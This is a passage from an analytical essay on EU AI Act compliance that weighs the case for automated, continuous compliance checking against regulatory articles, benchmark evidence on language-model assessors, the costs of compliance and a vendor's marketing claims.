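ISO/IEC 42001 brings no such presumption. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can still reuse much of the work, such as its internal audits and staff training. EN 18286 has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, but a match does not mean the requirements are equivalent.

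EN 18286 also requires providers to document which standards or in-house methods they use to meet each requirement, and why they chose them. The lender's written reason for its 3-point pass mark is an example. Following the standard would help the lender show that it used a proper procedure to choose the pass mark, but an authority could still decide that 683 records were too few.

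## Whether compliance should be automated and continuous

Van Bruwaene has not set out his case for automated, continuous compliance in one place. Pieced together from three short texts, it runs roughly like this:

1. Compliance review holds up AI projects. This is the "bottleneck" he described to Made in CA.
2. A system that passed its review can later go wrong. In KMWorld he advised firms to monitor every model for its whole life cycle, because no model is completely accurate. In the Chamber of Commerce post, Van Bruwaene added that standards keep "evolving".
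3. People working by hand cannot keep up. The introduction to the Made in CA interview, which may be the company's own wording, puts it as "oversight professionals need tools to keep pace".
4. Firms should therefore automate the checks and keep running them. The post offers "automated compliance checks" under the heading "Enable Continuous Monitoring".

A firm could accept that compliance should be automated without accepting that it should be continuous, or vice versa. Slow review is a reason to automate the checks, and change after launch is a reason to repeat them. A bank could have a committee review its model by hand every quarter, or run an automated check only once, before launch.

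### Is compliance really the bottleneck?

The first step has some support, though part of it comes from companies that sell governance software. ModelOp, one of these companies, reports in a 2025 survey that 44% of respondents found the governance process too slow. But 58% of leaders named a different problem, disconnected systems, as a top obstacle.

*Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail*, by the business research firm Gartner, reports that companies abandoned at least half of their generative AI projects after the proof of concept. It attributes this to poor data, inadequate risk controls, rising costs and unclear business value. Only one of these reasons concerns risk, and it is weak controls, not slow review. Faster compliance would not save a project that has no clear use. Review is probably a bottleneck in banking, where Van Bruwaene's company started, but it is unlikely to be the main one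 in every industry.

The second step is easier to defend. *Software Systems Compliance with the AI Act* (Scantamburlo, Falcarin and colleagues, 2024) assesses a delivery robot as an example and classifies it as high-risk because EU machinery law covered it. The AI Omnibus has since left machinery mostly to its own safety rules. Under its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the Commission must add requirements comparable to the AI Act's to those rules by August 2028. The robot's maker would have to revise its assessment twice, even if the robot stayed the same.

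Systems can also get worse when nobody changes them. For example, a lender's model trained on loans made when interest rates were low could become less accurate once rates rise.

But checking more often is not always better. Suppose the lender tests each month whether its model still works for one group of borrowers, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

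1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

"Continuous" should mean that each check runs as often as its result could usefully change. Daily tests would produce about 18 false alarms a year for each group, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. Testing daily would also add little information, because borrowers take months to default. A gap in the logs, however, is worth catching the same day.

### What the Act requires once, and what it requires throughout

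The EU AI Act mostly supports Van Bruwaene's view that compliance should be continuous. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risk continuously throughout the system's life. Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for post-market monitoring, collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use to check whether it still complies. Deployers must also monitor the system and report risks to the provider.

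In KMWorld, Van Bruwaene advises asking customers about their experience, which fits Article 72 well. An applicant's complaint may reveal an unfair refusal that looks normal in the logs.

The provider must complete a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market and repeat it after a substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), a system that keeps learning in use does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. For example, a lender that documented monthly retraining within set limits could probably retrain its system without a new assessment, but would probably need one if it added applicants' social media posts as a new input.

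| Provider's duty | When | Software can | A person must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Throughout the system's life | Rerun tests | Decide which remaining risks are acceptable |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Before marketing and after a substantial modification | Assemble the file | Decide whether the system complies |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | While the system is in use | Collect data and flag changes | Decide what to do about them |
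| Serious incident reports (Article 73) | Usually within 15 days of learning of the incident | Flag possible cases | Judge whether the system caused the harm |

The provider cannot hand the decisions in the last column to a vendor. It signs a declaration of conformity and so takes responsibility for the system. Deployers must assign human oversight to people who have the competence, training and authority for it. If a compliance tool wrongly passed a model, the authorities could still fine the provider that relied on the tool.

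The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it does not require firms to automate their compliance checks. A small firm with one model that rarely changes could do much of the ongoing compliance work with a calendar and a spreadsheet. The case for automation gets stronger as a firm runs more systems and updates them more often.

### How well software judges compliance

Scantamburlo and colleagues show what assessing compliance by hand can involve. In July 2023 they entered a competition at the University of St. Gallen in which 12 teams assessed four real AI systems against a draft of the Act. Their team of lawyers, computer scientists and ethics experts prepared by meeting every two weeks for six months and practising on a real company's system. At the competition they had a half-hour presentation and about 15 minutes of questions for each system, then wrote about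 three pages on it.

The team agreed on its scores by discussion, and the paper does not compare them with a known right answer, so the exercise provides little evidence about their accuracy. Scantamburlo and colleagues concluded that compliance can work if experts do it and companies build it into their existing procedures. Their conclusions support continuous compliance more than automated compliance, since they recommended logs and periodic reviews but thought only that specialised software might help with the documents.

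In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models judge compliance. They used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented high-risk systems, many with deliberate breaches. Three reviewers with legal training rated each system's likelihood of compliance from 1 to 5, and ten language models then rated the same excerpts.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on most measures, came within one point of the reviewers' median rating on 113 of the 120 excerpts (94%). One point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, but a program that always answered 3 would have come within one point of only 54% of the reviewers' individual ratings, so the model did much better than guessing.

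Other models were too lenient. One, o3 mini, rated 54.2% of the excerpts higher than the reviewers' median and only 1.7% lower. Leniency is the more dangerous error, because a system that wrongly passes goes on to affect people. When the researchers told another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh, it became less lenient but matched the reviewers less well overall. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A firm buying an automated assessor should still ask which model it uses and whether that model tends to be too lenient or too strict.

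The best reply to worries about such errors is that people make them too. The reviewers' agreement was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They disagreed most about risk management in a credit-scoring system, which one reviewer scored 1 and the other two scored 5, and three lawyers hired by a lender might split the same way.

That reply does not address anything outside the documents the models were given. A document can describe excellent human oversight that nobody carries out.

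The simpler tools that small firms are likely to try first do worse. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 free tools and ran six invented cases through the eight that used questionnaires. Ten of the 12 covered the Act's bans and the high-risk classification. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which account for most of the work on a high-risk system. None of the 12 visibly checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent before giving a result.

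Given the same prompt, one chatbot in the study wrongly classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o and correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The user was right, but a company could also object because it wanted a lighter category. Tao and colleagues conclude that the tools are useful for orientation but that relying on them could create "a false sense of compliance".

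Paid platforms may do better. The German company trail ML made one of the free checkers, which covered none of Articles 9 to 15. According to Stan (2026), in *Collibra acquires Munich’s trail ML to automate AI governance*, the company's commercial product tests whether a system's controls work and reruns the assessment whenever the evidence changes. This closely matches what Van Bruwaene recommends, but the description comes from Collibra, which bought trail ML, and Stan reports no test results.

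*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) takes automated compliance furthest. It argues that AI systems are becoming too large and changeable for people to assess by hand, and proposes two programs. An "Inspector" would look for breaches, and a "Mechanic" would fix them by filtering data, retraining the model or rewriting documents. The process would repeat until the Inspector found no breaches.

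This is a blueprint, and Marino and Lane report no tests of it. They accept that some of the necessary tools do not exist yet, that the Inspector would need complete and current information about the system, and that the two programs could get stuck in an endless loop.

Their plan to put the repaired system into use without a person testing it is also hard to reconcile with Article 43(4). Retraining a model to remove a bias could itself be a substantial modification, and the provider would then need a new conformity assessment before using the result. The provider could avoid this only by describing the repair in advance, which is hard to do for a fault it has not found yet. It would therefore be more practical to use the Inspector and have people make the repairs.

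### What compliance costs

The high cost of compliance is one of the main arguments for automation. Młodawski and Wolniak report in *Lightweight AI Governance (LAIG) Framework for SMEs* that a 50-person start-up could spend €216,000 to €319,000 in its first year on compliance for a single AI system.

They attribute this range to the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment. Their reference gives the title of a separate background study, but its link leads to a file named after the impact assessment. They give no page number or calculation. The range is therefore hard to check, and it also concerns a draft of the law.

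Much of the cost of compliance may come from the quality management system that Article 17 requires. People were already arguing about the cost of this system in 2021. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the policy analyst Ben Mueller included it in his estimate. Commission staff replied that their assessment left it out because most companies making AI already had such a system. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, put it at €400,000 or more and said the Commission's assumed wage of €32 an hour was too low.

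By contrast, Marino and colleagues cite an estimate of €7,500 for assessing one system. If both figures are roughly right, a tool that automates only the assessment would save a start-up a small part of its costs. Larger savings would have to come from setting up and running the quality management system. A platform could help with records and reminders, but staff would still have to follow the procedures. The Commission plans guidelines on a simplified quality management system for smaller firms, according to a list on IPEX, a document exchange for the EU's parliaments.

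Młodawski and Wolniak expect their semi-automated method to save work, but they had not measured time or cost when they published it. Their example lender, FinPay, is hypothetical, so their remark that its developers found the process natural is not evidence.

### The figures in the launch announcement

Co-founder Fion Lee-Madan said in the Benhamou Global Ventures announcement that with Asenion "companies can get up to 45%* more AI models into production". The note for the asterisk reads only "Gartner study for GenAI governance".

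The most likely source is a Gartner report of June 2025. According to a summary in *AI Maturity Matters*, a page from Monitaur, another software vendor, organisations with mature AI governance put 45% of their prototypes into production, compared with 31% for those with immature governance. The first rate is also about 45% higher than the second. Another Gartner survey has a 45% figure, but it measures how long projects last. *45% of Organizations With High AI Maturity Keep AI Projects Operational* (2025) reports that 45% of leaders in mature organisations said their AI projects stayed in production for at least three years, compared with 20% in immature ones.

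Neither comparison tests Asenion. Organisations with mature governance may also have better engineers, cleaner data and more money, any of which would help them launch more models. Lee-Madan presents a difference between two groups of companies as a benefit of buying one product.

The announcement also warns of "€40B+ at stake from 7% global revenue fines", again without a calculation. Article 99 of the Act caps fines at €35 million or 7% of revenue for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information. The higher amount applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. Fines of €40 billion at 7% would require companies with combined revenue of about €571 billion, and each would have to receive the maximum fine for a banned practice. At 3%, the same companies would owe at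 most about €17 billion.

The threat of fines is even weaker for small firms. A start-up with €5 million in revenue could pay at most €150,000 for breaching a high-risk duty. That is less than the low end of Młodawski and Wolniak's estimate of compliance costs, so fines alone would not justify the expense. But the authorities can also order a system off the market, which is much worse for a company with one product.

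### Other objections

Firms that automate compliance may produce excellent records of unsafe systems. Młodawski and Wolniak's own method carries this risk. Their software blocks a release until someone has completed every documentation item or marked it as not applicable with a one-sentence reason. A developer with a deadline can write that sentence in seconds, and Młodawski and Wolniak acknowledge that people may treat automated checklists as a formality.

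The best reply is that manual compliance has the same weakness and leaves less to inspect. A dated record at least shows who gave the poor reason and when. That helps only if somebody reads the records, and Stan writes that in this market "the duty is heavy and the checking is thin". She points to the Commission's 36-person unit for the most advanced models. National authorities, rather than that unit, will supervise most high-risk systems, but they may be short of staff too. Until they start inspecting, firms need someone inside with the power to stop a launch.

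Van Bruwaene sells what he recommends, but Scantamburlo's team and the Cambridge researchers Marino and Lane also recommend repeated checks. Evidence that the products work is weaker. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) reports a survey of 360 organisations, in which those with an AI governance platform were 3.4 times as likely to achieve highly effective AI governance. As with the 45% figure, well-run organisations may be more likely to buy a platform. A customer could learn more by giving the vendor ten systems with known faults and counting how many of the faults the software finds.

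The postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest is a better reason to hesitate. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance on post-market monitoring plans, including a voluntary template. That is only three months before the first of those rules apply, so a firm that buys a monitoring product now may have to reconfigure it to fit the guidance.

But for a lender, the extra time that Bartoletti wants companies to use is shorter than it looks. The lender has to start keeping good records on loans made in December 2026 if it wants to know by December 2027 how many borrowers default within a year. It can keep those records in ordinary logs before it chooses any compliance software.

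The AI Omnibus confirms that a high-risk system lawfully on the market or in service before the rules apply can generally continue without the new duties as long as its design stays the same. A lender could therefore delay compliance by leaving an old model unchanged, even if a newer one would be fairer. A significant change to the design would trigger all the high-risk duties at once.
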